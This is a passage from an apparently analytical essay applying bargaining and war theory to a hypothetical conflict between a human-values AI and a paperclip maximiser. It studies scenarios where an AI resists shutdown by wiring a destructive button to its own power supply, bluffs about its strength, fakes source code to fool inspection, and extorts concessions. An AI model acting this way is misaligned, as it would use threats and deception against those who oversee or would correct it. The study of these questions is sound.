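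These gains shrink when both sides are linear and patient. Each then has its own most efficient use for every resource, and Forethought doubts that any compromise could do much better than dividing the resources and letting each side pursue its own projects. An exception would be a *hybrid good*, which serves both goals, such as a society whose members are both blissful and wise. There is little scope for hybrid goods with paperclips, although people could perhaps live in buildings made of them. The asteroid example works because the two sides differ in the raw materials they can use best, and there would be little to trade if both mainly needed energy.

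### Goods that cannot be divided

The "head on a plate" objection from the 2017 thread concerns a prize that only one side can have. Suppose the human-values agent wants the maximiser gone for its own sake, and values this as much as 30 units of resources. War has an 80% chance of achieving it, which adds 24 units to the 64 the agent already expected from fighting. War is then worth 88 units to the agent, so it would concede at most 12 to a maximiser that kept running. The maximiser wants at least 16, so no division of the stock will satisfy both.

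Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize could in principle cause a war between rational states, but he doubts that this happens often. He thinks the obstacle to sharing a prize is usually politics rather than the prize itself. States can pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana from France and Alaska from Russia. Mafia families have apparently avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. The Franco-Prussian War grew out of a dispute over which prince would take the Spanish throne. The two candidates could in principle have taken turns, but presumably nobody suggested this because it would have broken too many conventions to work.

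A paperclip maximiser would agree to its own destruction more readily than a king would, because it values its existence only as a means of making paperclips. If it could be sure that somebody would turn 20 units into paperclips after its death, it would prefer that to a war worth 16. The human-values agent would keep 80 units and get the maximiser's death, which it values at another 30, for a total of 110 instead of the 88 it would expect from war.

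Powell goes further and argues that indivisibility never removes the bargaining range. A war over an indivisible prize is already a lottery, and fighting destroys part of the prize, so both sides would do better with a lottery that has the same odds and no fighting. In the example, the human-values agent would have an 80% chance of taking all 100 units and turning the maximiser off, and the maximiser would have a 20% chance of doing the same to it. The lottery is worth 104 to the human-values agent, compared with 88 from war, and 20 to the maximiser, compared with 16. Powell shows that the lottery is still better when the amount of destruction depends on who wins.

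Powell compares the lottery to binding arbitration, which saves both parties the cost of going to court if their chances are about the same in either place. Arbitration saves them nothing if the loser can ignore the ruling and sue anyway. He therefore classes indivisibility as a kind of commitment problem. The lottery also requires the two sides to agree on the odds.

### Agents that prefer to gamble

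Fearon's result assumes that neither side likes risk for its own sake. A maximiser might like risk if the value it got from resources grew faster than the resources themselves, perhaps because it needs an enormous factory before it can use most of its metal. If it valued resources by their cube, it would value a 20% chance of 80 units as much as a guaranteed 47 or so. A human-values agent that values resources linearly would concede at most 36, so no fixed share would be acceptable to both.

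Fearon compares leaders who like risk this much to compulsive gamblers and doubts that there have been many. Powell's simpler answer is to replace the war with a peaceful lottery. The maximiser would have the same 20% chance of winning as in a war, but would win 100 units instead of 80, so it would prefer the lottery however much it likes risk. The human-values agent would also gain, because it would keep its 80% chance of winning and the prize would be larger.

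### Agents that want the war itself

Powell's lottery is better than war only for a side that would rather avoid the fighting and destruction. Fearon makes an exception for states that enjoy fighting "as a consumption good". The lottery is worth 20 units to the maximiser, and the war is worth 16 plus any enjoyment it gets from fighting, so it would turn down the lottery if that enjoyment were worth more than 4. If the enjoyment were worth more than 20, it would turn down every share that a linear human-values agent was willing to concede.

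Spite, which narrowed the range of possible deals in the previous section, can also make the lottery unattractive. Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton point out in *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* that a spiteful agent minds the destruction in a war less because its rival suffers from it too. Here the human-values agent is the likely winner and can expect to bear 16 of the 20 units of destruction. On the earlier scoring, a maximiser that loses more than a quarter of a point for each unit that goes to people therefore prefers war to Powell's lottery, though it might still accept a lottery that gave it better odds.

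No such adjustment works if both sides are spiteful enough. So far, paperclips have been merely useless to the human-values agent. If each side also loses a full point for every unit the other gets, the maximiser will accept no less than 26 units and the human-values agent will concede no more than 26. One side's gain is then exactly the other's loss, so peace produces no joint gain for them to share. If they dislike each other's success any more than this, the maximiser's minimum is more than the human-values agent will concede, and no division suits both.

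A pure paperclip maximiser isn't spiteful, but an agent modelled on people might be. Macé and colleagues observe that few people want to harm others unconditionally, while the wish to punish perceived wrongdoing is found everywhere. An AI trained to imitate people who retaliate when it does them no good could learn to do the same. Macé and colleagues admit that an AI known to be less spiteful might receive worse offers in bargaining, but they expect this effect to be small, partly because rivals may not know how spiteful the AI is. Spite can also cause a fight when a rival doesn't know about it. Suppose it lowers the most the human-values agent will concede from 36 units to 26. If the maximiser doesn't know this and demands 30, the agent will fight over terms it would otherwise have accepted.

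## Judging how strong the other side is

In most of the examples so far, both sides have known the odds of a war. In practice, the human-values agent would have to estimate those odds, and how much it must offer the maximiser to shut down, partly from what the maximiser chose to show it. The maximiser gains by seeming stronger than it is, because it can then demand more.

Suppose the maximiser is either weak, with a 5% chance of winning a war, or strong, with a 40% chance. The maximiser knows which it is, but the human-values agent doesn't. If a war destroys 20 of the 100 units of resources and the winner takes the rest, a weak maximiser can expect 4 units from fighting and a strong one can expect 32. The human-values agent can expect 76 units from fighting a weak maximiser and 48 from fighting a strong one. Trying to shut the maximiser down by force therefore means an expected loss of 24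 units if it is weak and 52 if it is strong.

### A single offer

Suppose the human-values agent makes one offer, and the maximiser accepts if the offer at least matches its war value and fights otherwise. Both a strong and a weak maximiser would accept 32 units, but only a weak one would accept 4. The agent gains nothing by offering an amount between 4 and 32, because a strong maximiser would still fight and a weak one would have accepted 4.

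| Offer | Kept if the maximiser is weak | Kept if it is strong | Average if the chance of weakness is 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 units | 68 | 68 | 68 |
| 4 units | 96 | 48, after a war | 76.8 |

Compared with the generous offer, the low one gains the agent 28 units if the maximiser is weak and costs it 20 if the maximiser is strong. If w is the probability of weakness, the low offer is better when

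$$28w > 20(1 - w), \quad \text{or} \quad w > \frac{20}{48} \approx 0.42.$$

If a human-values agent with linear value thinks there is a 60% chance that the maximiser is weak, it should make the low offer and accept a 40% risk of war. A strong maximiser will turn the offer down, and the two will fight even though neither has made a mistake and both would have given up some resources to avoid war.

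The agent would be more cautious if war did more damage. If fighting destroyed half the stock, the low offer would be better only when the chance that the other side is weak was above 74%. Risk aversion would also make the agent more cautious. Even at a 60% chance that the other side is weak, an agent that values resources by their square root gets about 8.25 points from the generous offer and 8.03 from the low one, so it would give up the 32 units.

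Fearon proves a more general result for a state that can seize territory, after which its opponent either accepts the loss or fights. If the first state can't learn how much its opponent minds the costs of war, and its own costs are fairly low, then under broad conditions the best amount for it to seize carries some risk of war. This can happen even when the two states agree on who would probably win.

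Fey and Ramsay (2011) show in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* that, under some mild conditions, no bargaining procedure can rule out war if both sides are free to refuse an agreement. This happens in the running example if there is an 80% chance that the maximiser is weak. A procedure that never led to war would have to give a weak maximiser as much as a strong one, because otherwise the weak one would behave as if it were strong. Either type would get at least 32 units, leaving the human-values agent with at most 68. The agent would refuse to take part, because it can expect 70.4 from attacking straight away.

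Fey and Ramsay also find that uncertainty about the other side's costs may do relatively little harm, while uncertainty about its strength makes peace much harder to guarantee. If everyone knows that a rival has a 20% chance of winning, and each side bears its own costs, then 20 units will satisfy the rival however high or low its costs are. When the odds are in doubt, no such figure is available. The human-values agent knows what a paperclip maximiser wants, so most of its uncertainty will be about strength, which is the kind that makes peace harder to guarantee.

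### Claims and signals

Asking the maximiser how strong it is would not help. If the answer "strong" got it 32 units, a weak maximiser would give that answer too, and the human-values agent would learn nothing. Fearon shows that when a state can announce anything without penalty, the state making the demand will generally demand the same amount whatever its opponent announces, and the risk of war stays the same.

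He gives an example from July 1914, just before the First World War. On 21 July, the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military measures against Serbia. The warning was sincere, but it had little effect on German leaders, who knew that Russia would have said the same if it had been bluffing. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg".

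A signal is informative only if a weaker rival would be reluctant to copy it. According to Fearon, states try to send such signals by mobilising troops, signing alliances or making public threats that would be embarrassing to withdraw. They can also build weapons, though this adds to their strength as well as showing it. Such signals don't necessarily make war less likely, since some of them work because they create a risk of war that a less determined state would not accept.

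*Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises* (Tarar and Leventoğlu, 2008) examines public threats in a dispute over something that can be divided. A leader who has vowed to accept no less than a certain share suffers a penalty for backing down. A maximiser could create a similar penalty for itself by rigging some of its factories to blow up if it settled for less than it had announced.

In the running example, suppose a strong maximiser commits to demanding 40 units. The human-values agent would concede this to a maximiser it believed to be strong, so a weak maximiser would make the same commitment. A strong maximiser can show that it is strong only by demanding more than 52 units, which is more than the agent would concede even to a strong rival. The agent then knows that it faces a strong maximiser, but the two fight anyway. The signal is believable only when it rules out every possible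 deal, a pattern that Tarar and Leventoğlu also find in their model.

A moderate commitment can prevent a war without revealing the maximiser's strength. Suppose both weak and strong maximisers commit to accepting no less than 20 units. The lowest offer a weak maximiser will accept rises from 4 to 20, so the human-values agent saves only 12 units if the low offer is accepted, and still loses 20 if the maximiser is strong. The low offer is now better only if the maximiser is more than 62.5% likely to be weak. At 60%, the agent gives up 32 units and avoids war, though a weak maximiser gets 28 units more than its strength warrants.

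A strong rival may also have reasons to hide its strength. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could defeat Japan. The Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew how much its own army had improved. Most historians who have studied the case closely think Japan would have compromised if Russia had also compromised. But the Russians had no reason to believe Japanese boasts, and a convincing explanation of how Japan planned to win would have helped Russia defeat the plan.

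Fearon is cautious about generalising from such cases. If hidden strength often mattered, an opponent's firmness should sometimes have led leaders to lower their estimate of their own chances of winning. He knew of no clear example of this in any international crisis, although leaders often revised their views of an opponent's willingness to fight.

### Proof in return for a promise

The participant who defended peace in the 2017 LessWrong thread proposed a remedy for Japan's problem. Suppose one AI claims to have a hidden advantage but says that proving this would use the advantage up. The other AI can offer to agree on a procedure for checking the claim and bind itself beforehand to give up a larger share if the check succeeds. It might do this by letting the first AI watch it build a successor that visibly contains the promise. Once the check succeeds, the first AI no longer needs the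 advantage, because the other is already bound to give it the larger share.

In the running example, the human-values agent would promise 32 units to a maximiser that passed the check and 4 to one that failed or refused. It would keep 68 units in the first case and 96 in the second, which averages 84.8 if the maximiser has a 60% chance of being weak. This is 8 units more than it can expect from making the low offer, which destroys the same amount on average.

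Other participants doubted that the check could be arranged. Mentioning a hidden advantage prompts the other side to look for one. The advantage might also be a way of cheating on promises, in which case it would be unsafe to reveal it in exchange for a promise. Another objection was that the side making the promise would have to open its successor's source code to inspection, which might give away its own secrets. Both sides would then have to reveal everything to a neutral arbiter that controlled all the resources, which would amount to merging before the bargaining began.

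A weak maximiser might also fool the check. One commenter mentioned wooden missiles in a North Korean military parade, and fake source code had already come up in the thread. The maximiser would have a strong reason to try, because a convincing fake would get it 32 units instead of 4.

### A simulated war or a small one

The same participant suggested that two AIs about to go to war could instead agree on a way to predict its outcome. They could bind themselves to accept the result, then either simulate the war or fight a real one over 1% of the universe.

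A war over one of the 100 units would destroy about 0.2 units. If the winner takes everything that remains, a weak maximiser can expect about 5 units and a strong one about 40, compared with 4 and 32 from a full war. With a 60% chance that the maximiser is weak, the human-values agent can expect 80.8 units, 4 more than from the low offer. The agent doesn't need to find out beforehand how strong the maximiser is. A weak maximiser gains nothing by claiming to be strong if it then has to fight.

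This depends on the small war having the same odds as the large one, which would be difficult to arrange. Each side would want to send its whole army to fight over the 1%, because the other 99% would depend on the result. Some advantages would also not show up in a small war. For example, a maximiser that could win only by a surprise attack on its rival's power supply would have no reason to accept a contest that left the power supply out.

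The two sides could simulate the war thousands of times without destroying anything, then divide the resources according to the average result. That would suit a risk-averse agent better than staking everything on one battle. But the result would be reliable only if both sides entered complete and truthful information. Japan would have had to enter its plan of attack, and a weak maximiser could enter an army that did not exist. The two sides would therefore still need a way to check each other's claims, which a small war avoids by testing real forces.

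### Different starting beliefs

Even if neither side hides anything, they might disagree about the odds. Suppose the human-values agent thinks it has a 90% chance of winning, the maximiser puts its own chance at 40%, and war would destroy a fifth of the 100 units. The agent then expects 72 units from fighting and the maximiser expects 32. These add up to 104, so no division of the 100 units can satisfy both. At this level of destruction, the same problem arises whenever the two sides' estimates of their own chances add up to more than 125%.

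Fearon, following the economist John Harsanyi, holds that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. On this view, any disagreement comes from private information, and sharing that information would end the disagreement. Fearon allows that military analysts with identical facts may still disagree because war is complicated, but he attributes this to the limits of their reasoning.

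A commenter in the 2017 thread pointed out that Aumann's agreement theorem also requires the agents to have the same priors, the probabilities they assign before seeing any evidence. Two AIs with different designers and training may well have different priors.

The reply was that one can usually redescribe a difference in priors as a difference in values. Suppose an agent thinks a coin is fair but cares nine times as much about what happens if it lands heads. It will make the same choices as an agent that cares equally about both outcomes and thinks heads has a 90% chance. Two AIs that disagree about the odds can therefore bargain as if they shared a prior and wanted different things. A critic objected that this helps with making decisions but not with predicting what will happen. It also requires each side to know the other's utility function, and the critic suspected that it would fail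 in complicated cases.

The reply is more useful than the critic allowed, because agents with different beliefs can bet. If the human-values agent expects 72 units from a full war and the maximiser expects 32, no fixed division will satisfy both. A war over 1% of the stock would satisfy both if they were bound to give the winner the rest. The human-values agent would then expect about 90 units and the maximiser about 40. A simulation would be harder to agree on, since the two sides would probably also disagree about how to build it.

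### Disclosure on conditions

One participant wanted to settle the matter with a formal model and sketched how to build one. It would start with a take-it-or-leave-it game in which one player privately knows how much a war would harm it, then add a move that lets both players agree to reveal information before they bargain. The participant suspected that a lack of information serious enough to cause a war might also stop the two sides from agreeing to share information.

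Anthony DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk later built a similar model in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023). Each player can hand its decisions over to a device, which could be a computer program. The device examines the other player's device, then determines whether to disclose its owner's private information and what its owner will do. For example, a device might reveal its owner's strength only if the other device is committed to giving a fair share in return.

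Their main result is a *folk theorem*, the name game theorists give to results showing that a wide range of outcomes can be stable. An outcome is stable here if it is an equilibrium, meaning that neither player expects to gain by switching to a different device while the other keeps its own. The theorem identifies the stable outcomes as exactly those that meet two conditions:

- The outcome is *feasible*, which means that some joint plan would produce it, possibly with the help of a random draw that both players can see.
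- The outcome is *interim individually rational*. Each player, knowing its own private information but not the other's, expects at least as much as it could secure if the other player were committed to punishing it.

If war is the worst punishment available, the second condition guarantees a strong maximiser at least 32 units and a weak one at least 4. The proof uses devices that disclose everything and carry out the plan when they meet the matching device. If a device meets one that doesn't match, it discloses nothing and punishes the other device's owner.

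In earlier work by Françoise Forges, players could make conditional promises but couldn't prove private information. Outcomes then had to meet a third condition, *incentive compatibility*, which requires that no player would gain by lying about its type. Giving 32 units to a strong maximiser and 4 to a weak one fails this condition, since the weak one would claim to be strong. Letting players prove their type removes this problem because a weak maximiser can't prove that it is strong.

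### When proof alone is not enough

The ability to prove one's strength is often enough without any conditions attached. A strong maximiser would prove that it was strong, and the human-values agent would conclude that any maximiser that stayed silent was weak. Economists call this process *unravelling*. DiGiovanni and Clifton describe a case in which it fails.

Two countries are close to war over some territory. The first doesn't know whether the second has a weak army or a strong one. The second also has a weak point in one of two places, and the first would lose on average if it picked one of the two places at random and attacked there. Inspectors who assessed the army would also find the weak point.

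The same thing could happen to the maximiser. Suppose a sneak attack in the right place would gain the human-values agent 5 units and make the maximiser lose 8, while an attack in the wrong place would lose the agent 6. The agent will not attack on a fifty-fifty guess, because it would lose half a unit on average. If a strong maximiser allows an inspection, the agent will offer it 32 units and then attack in the right place, leaving it with 24. The maximiser does better to refuse the inspection and fight for an expected 32. Its refusal therefore doesn't show that it is weak, and when the chance of weakness is 60%, the agent goes back to the low offer.

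With conditional disclosure, the maximiser's device can require terms before it lets the inspectors in. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022), an earlier version of the paper, uses two terms: a share equal to the second country's chance of winning, and a promise to leave the weak point alone. On these terms a strong maximiser would get 40 units and a weak one 5, in both cases more than from a war. The human-values agent would avoid war with either type and keep 60 or 95 units, an average of 81 compared with 76.8 from the low offer.

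In the earlier version, the conditions would be unnecessary if the second country could prove the strength of its army without revealing the weak point, because ordinary disclosure would be enough. But the two facts may be hard to separate. DiGiovanni and Clifton imagine a village at the foot of a mountain, whose warriors are tougher the higher up they are camped, so proof of their toughness also reveals something about where they are. The villagers want enemy paratroopers to land as far up the mountain as possible, so if their warriors are camped low down, they would rather not reveal it. In the worked example, only villages with more than about a 38% chance of winning disclose their position, and the others end up at war. An AI would have the equivalent problem if its neural network's strength and vulnerabilities were mixed up in the same set of numbers.

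### What the model assumes

The devices in the proof cooperate only with an exact counterpart, so a trivial difference in the code would cause a war. A more flexible program would cooperate with any program that cooperates with it. But if two such programs simulate each other to predict what the other will do, neither ever finishes.

DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by adapting an idea from the researcher Caspar Oesterheld. At each level of simulation there is a small probability, ε, that the program cooperates without checking, and a shared random signal makes both programs do so together. Sooner or later the chain of simulations stops. The price is that a cheat can occasionally exploit a program that didn't check. On average, the cheat gains no more than

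$$\bar{u}\left(\frac{1}{(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right),$$

where ū is the most that any player could get from the game. If ū is 100 units and ε is 1%, the limit is about 2 units.

Some of the 2017 objections concern the model's assumptions that nobody can forge a disclosure and that the devices control what their owners do. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that it would be hard in practice to show that an agent runs the code it has shared, and that sharing the code could give away the secrets it was supposed to protect.

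They suggest two ways to reduce that danger. An AI could keep its strategy and its private information in separate modules and reveal only the strategy. Alternatively, both AIs could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only the agreed information. If a copy tried to send anything else, the box would delete its contents. This would largely remove the need for an arbiter, because the box makes no decisions, but a maximiser could still put a misleading copy in it.

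The model also assumes that both players start with the same prior beliefs. DiGiovanni and Clifton say that neither present-day AI systems nor human institutions have the necessary transparency and power to make binding promises, and they present their result as an ideal standard. AIs whose developers had not coordinated might be unable to understand each other's commitments.

Even for agents that meet every assumption, the theorem shows only that peace is possible. The low offer, with its 40% risk of war, also satisfies both of the theorem's conditions, so it remains a stable outcome. There are also many peaceful outcomes, because a strong maximiser could accept 35 units or 40. If the human-values agent's device will offer only 35 and the maximiser's device will accept no less than 40, each will treat the other as a cheat, and they may fight even though both agents would have preferred either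 figure to war.

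## Settling the share

If the human-values agent is certain to win a war that would destroy 20 of the 100 units, both sides would rather agree on any paperclip share between 0 and 20 units than fight. They still have to choose a share, and the human-values agent would like to concede 1 unit while the maximiser would like to get 19. Two suggestions from the 2017 exchange also produce different shares. Dividing the stock in proportion to each side's chance of winning gives paperclips nothing, because the maximiser has no chance, while the X/2 rule gives them 10 units.

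### Nash's bargaining solution

In *The Bargaining Problem*, the mathematician John Nash (1950) proposed a general way to choose a deal when two people can both gain by cooperating, but in more than one way. He assumed that both are highly rational, equally good at bargaining and fully informed about what the other wants. He measured every deal from the disagreement point, the pair of outcomes the two sides get if they reach no agreement. In the paperclip case, the disagreement point is war, which leaves the human-values agent with 80 units and the maximiser with none.

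Nash looked for a rule that meets four conditions:

- No other available deal is better for both sides.
- The choice doesn't depend on the units in which each side measures value.
- If the situation looks the same from both sides, both gain the same amount.
- If the two sides would choose a certain deal from a long list, they would still choose it after losing some of the other options.

Only one rule meets all four. It selects the deal with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the disagreement point. If the paperclip share is s, the human-values agent gains 20 − s compared with war and the maximiser gains s, so the product is

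$$(20 - s)\,s.$$

This is 75 when s is 5, 100 when s is 10, and 75 when s is 15. The peak is at 10, so X/2 goes to paperclips, as in the 2017 answer.

The proof starts with the deal whose gains have the largest product, measured in units that make each side's gain from it equal to 1. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2. If one did, the two sides could agree to a small chance of that deal and otherwise keep the first one, which would raise the product above 1. All the available deals therefore fit inside a larger, symmetrical set in which gains never add up to more than 2. The first and third conditions allow only one choice from that set, the deal in which each side gains 1. Under the fourth condition, that deal is still the choice when the extra deals are removed.

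The simplest paperclip case doesn't need that last step, because the gains from peace are already symmetrical. Nash notes that when both sides value a common medium such as money linearly, each makes the same profit. Here the medium is resources, and each side gains 10 units. Someone who rejects the fourth condition can still accept this answer.

The second condition means that nobody has to decide how many paperclips are worth a human life. If each unit of metal makes a trillion paperclips, the product is a trillion times larger at every share, but it still peaks at 10. The rule identifies terms that two self-interested agents of equal skill might both accept, whether or not paperclips morally deserve 10 units.

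When the human-values agent has only an 80% chance of winning, the expected value of war is 64 units for it and 16 for the paperclip maximiser, and Nash's rule gives paperclips 26 units. Dividing the stock in proportion to strength would give them 20, because the stronger side would get 16 of the 20 units saved by avoiding war, whereas Nash's rule splits those units equally. If the human-values agent is risk-averse and values resources by their square root, Nash's rule gives paperclips about 33 units, because the agent has more to fear from a breakdown in bargaining.

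The two gains needn't be equal when the sides value things differently. In Nash's example, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in return for a pen, a toy and a knife. Bill gains 12 points and Jack gains 5. In the earlier example with 50 units of planets and 50 of asteroids, the rule gives the maximiser about 41 units of asteroids. Compared with war, the maximiser gains 46 points and the human-values agent gains about 15.

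### A rival rule

Many people find the fourth condition strange. A side with some very favourable options can offer to give them up in return for a concession, so one might expect it to get less if it loses those options.

Kalai and Smorodinsky proposed a rule in 1975 that replaces this condition with the requirement that a side should not end up worse off when the available deals improve for it. Their rule gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain without leaving the other worse off than at the disagreement point.

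In the simplest paperclip case, each side could gain at most 20 units, so both get half of that and paperclips again get 10. The two rules differ if the human-values agent has no use for more than 90 units. It can then gain at most 10 over war, while the maximiser can still gain 20. Nash's rule still gives paperclips 10 units, because the deals it no longer values are ones it would not have got anyway. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the share has to satisfy

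$$\frac{20 - s}{10} = \frac{s}{20},$$

which gives paperclips 13⅓ units. Each side then gets two thirds of its maximum gain.

The rival rule fits the way people haggle, since an agent that could never use 100 units gives up less by settling for 90. But when unused options affect the outcome, each side has a reason to argue about which options count. Neither consideration seems decisive. The choice of rule moves 3⅓ units in this example, much less than the 20 that a war would destroy.

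### A button that destroys half

One participant in the 2017 exchange remarked that a paperclipper with a button that could "nuke half of our utility" would get more from a merger. Nash's first paper took the disagreement point as given. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1953) extended the method to situations where threats can play a role. Each side first commits to what it will do if the talks fail. These threats set the disagreement point, from which the two sides then bargain.

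Value is *transferable* if one side can pay the other in something that both value linearly. Resources are transferable in this sense when neither side is risk-averse. If T is the total available under peace, and the human-values agent and the maximiser would get h and m at the disagreement point, their shares under the agreement are

$$\frac{T}{2} + \frac{h - m}{2} \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{T}{2} - \frac{h - m}{2}.$$

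Each side gets half of the total plus half of its lead over the other side at the disagreement point. A side that would be behind there has a negative lead, so it gets less than half.

| | Human-values agent after a war | Maximiser after a war | Human-values agent under a deal | Paperclips under a deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No button | 80 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Button that halves what the winner has left | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
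| Button that destroys everything | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |

The maximiser can't win in any of these rows, but it gains half a unit for each extra unit of damage it can threaten. With a powerful enough button, it does as well as it would if the two agents were equally strong. It can even gain from a threat that would hurt it, as long as carrying out the threat would hurt the human-values agent more.

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, reach the same result by a different method. They split a two-player game into a part where the players' interests coincide and a part where they are directly opposed. In the first part, both players receive the average of their original payoffs. In the second, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's. A player's *CoCo value* (short for cooperative-competitive value) is the best result in the first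 part plus that player's result in the second.

*Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) gives the following example, with the first player's payoff written first.

| | Second player chooses left | Second player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses top | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| First player chooses bottom | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

The largest total is 680, at the bottom left, so the cooperative part is worth 340 to each player. In the competitive part, the first player chooses bottom and the second chooses right, which puts the first player ahead by 200. Half of this difference is added to the first player's 340 and subtracted from the second's, giving CoCo values of 440 and 240. To reach these values, the players choose the bottom left and the first pays the second 160. The second player can demand this payment because moving right would reduce the first player's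 payoff by 300.

The claim about the button does not depend on one formula. According to Kalai and Kalai, several well-known solutions for two players with transferable value, including Nash's, give the same answer. Kohlberg and Neyman, in *Cooperative strategic games*, define a value for any number of players that also reflects their ability to threaten one another.

The human-values agent might doubt the threat, however, because a maximiser that has lost the war makes no more paperclips by pressing the button. Nash's method assumes that both sides carry out their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, offer a firmer basis for his solution, and say that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the two sides meet repeatedly and can sign contracts. A maximiser facing a single war could instead wire the button to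 its own power supply, so that shutting the maximiser down triggers the button automatically.

### Whether to pay

Once the maximiser has wired up the button and nothing can disconnect it, conceding 30 units looks sensible, because the human-values agent then keeps 70 and would keep only 40 if it fought.

The case for refusing depends on what the maximiser would have done if it had expected a refusal. The button makes no paperclips, so the maximiser has no reason to wire it up unless somebody will give in to the threat. Rivals therefore have a reason to prepare such threats against an agent known to give in, but not against one known to refuse.

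Suppose the human-values agent announces that it will concede 10 units whether or not there is a button. If the maximiser believes this, it accepts, because a war would leave it with nothing. If it doesn't believe it and holds out for 30, they fight and the button goes off. With r as the chance that the maximiser backs down, refusing to pay more is better when

$$90r + 40(1 - r) > 70, \quad \text{or} \quad r > 0.6.$$

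A human-values agent that expects to meet other rivals might refuse at a lower chance, since a payment now could encourage more threats later. But this argument is weaker if the maximiser bound itself before it knew anything about its opponent. A refusal then can't change what the maximiser does, and the human-values agent loses 30 more units than it would by paying.

A useful test for extortion is whether the maximiser would act the same way if it knew that nobody would ever give it anything to stop. A maximiser with a 20% chance of winning would still defend its power supply, because doing so gives it an expected 16 units for paperclips. It would not wire up the button. The human-values agent can therefore give up resources for peace with a rival that has real prospects in a war, while refusing to give up any more because of the button.

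This test is a problem for the original X/2 answer. If the maximiser is certain to lose, its resistance produces no paperclips either, except perhaps a few during the delay. Destroying 20 units as it loses is then much like pressing a small button, and a strict refuser should not give up 10 units to prevent it. Giving up the 10 units is easier to defend if the human-values agent's own attack would use up the 20, for instance as fuel and weapons. The maximiser would then be making no threat, and the two would be dividing what they save by avoiding the attack.

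A maximiser could also try to pass the test by changing its goals. It could rewrite itself, or build a successor, so that it truly preferred a ruined universe to one without it. It would then press the button even if nobody would ever concede anything to stop it. The human-values agent would have to work out why its rival had this preference. If the maximiser adopted it to improve its bargaining position, conceding would reward the same tactic in a different form.

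### A rule that gives threats less weight

Kalai and Kalai's CoCo value does nothing to discourage extortion. It gives paperclips 30 units when the maximiser has the button, the same as Nash's method. One condition behind it is that having an extra action available, such as the button, should never leave a player worse off.

A later proposal, the *ROSE value* (random-order surplus extraction), tries to reduce the reward. It averages the results of two imaginary cases, with a different side moving first in each. The side that moves first assumes that the other will do what is best for itself, so it has to leave the other at least as much as it would get that way. The first side takes as much as it can on those terms, and the second gets the rest of the largest possible total.

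In the paperclip case, suppose the maximiser would take 30 of the 100 units if the human-values agent left it running without a deal. If the human-values agent moves first, it can bind itself to attack unless the maximiser takes nothing. The maximiser gets nothing either way, so it accepts a token share, and the human-values agent keeps practically all 100 units. If the maximiser moves first, it binds itself to taking 30 units unless they make a deal. The human-values agent's best reply is to attack, which would leave it with 80 units, so the maximiser has to offer it 80 and can keep only 20. The average of the maximiser's two shares, 0 and 20, is 10, the same as in Nash's solution.

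Suppose the maximiser can also arm a button that its own shutdown would trigger. If the human-values agent moves first, the outcome doesn't change, because the maximiser gains nothing from arming the button. If the maximiser moves first and arms it, an attack would leave the human-values agent with only 40 units, so that agent does best by letting the maximiser take 30. The average share for paperclips rises from 10 to 15, compared with 30 under the CoCo value.

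Under the ROSE value, the maximiser gains nothing from a cruder kind of threat. Suppose the button could destroy 40 of the human-values agent's units whatever that agent did. Pressing it would lower the agent's best reply from 80 units to 40, but it would also reduce the total from 100 to 60. The maximiser could still extract only 20, and its average share would stay at 10. A button that punishes only certain replies is more dangerous, and the ROSE value's inventor admits that such conditional threats still benefit the agent making them.

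The drawback of resisting threats in this way is that players get no reward for holding out, even when they are only declining to do a favour. In one of Kalai and Kalai's examples, a player can do nothing, or give up $1 so that the other player gains $3. Under the CoCo value, the first player gives up the $1 and receives $2 from the other, so each ends up $1 better off. Under the ROSE value, the first player gets back the $1 and perhaps a cent more.

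### The search for a neutral starting point

These rules all need a baseline for measuring gains and threats, and the two agents may not agree on one. The human-values agent might start from a war without the button, in which it has 80 units and the maximiser has none. From that baseline, the maximiser's demand for 30 units looks like extortion. The maximiser might start from a world where nobody attacks anybody, in which it takes 30 units and leaves 70. From that baseline, the human-values agent is making the threat, since it says it will destroy the maximiser unless the maximiser gives up what it already has.

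It is also too broad to define a threat as any action that would hurt the agent carrying it out. Suppose one person proposes how to divide a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other refuses. Rejecting a 99-to-1 split costs the second person money, but few people would call it extortion. A ban on threats defined this way would also forbid the human-values agent from refusing to give up resources for the button, because refusal could leave it with 40 units instead of 70.

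Two agents with a strict rule against giving in can therefore destroy each other. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If both refuse because each sees the other's refusal as a threat, they crash. A human-values agent that will never concede more than 10 units and a maximiser that will press its button unless it gets 30 are in the same position, and each may sincerely believe that it is only resisting blackmail.

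### When both sides commit first

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) argues that being the first to make an irrevocable demand can be a great advantage. If war is worth 64 units to the human-values agent and 16 to the maximiser, and peace would save 20, whichever side commits first can claim almost all of that saving, leaving the other a token payment. The agent would end up with about 84 units if it committed first, and the maximiser with about 36 if it did.

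In *Causes of War*, Baliga and Sjöström (2024) use an example from Schelling's later work to show how this goes wrong. Two people bargain by letter, and each letter becomes binding as soon as its writer signs it. If the letters cross in the post, both writers may have bound themselves to incompatible demands. From a stock of 100 units, the human-values agent demands 84 and the maximiser demands 36, a total of 120, so they fight if both have committed themselves.

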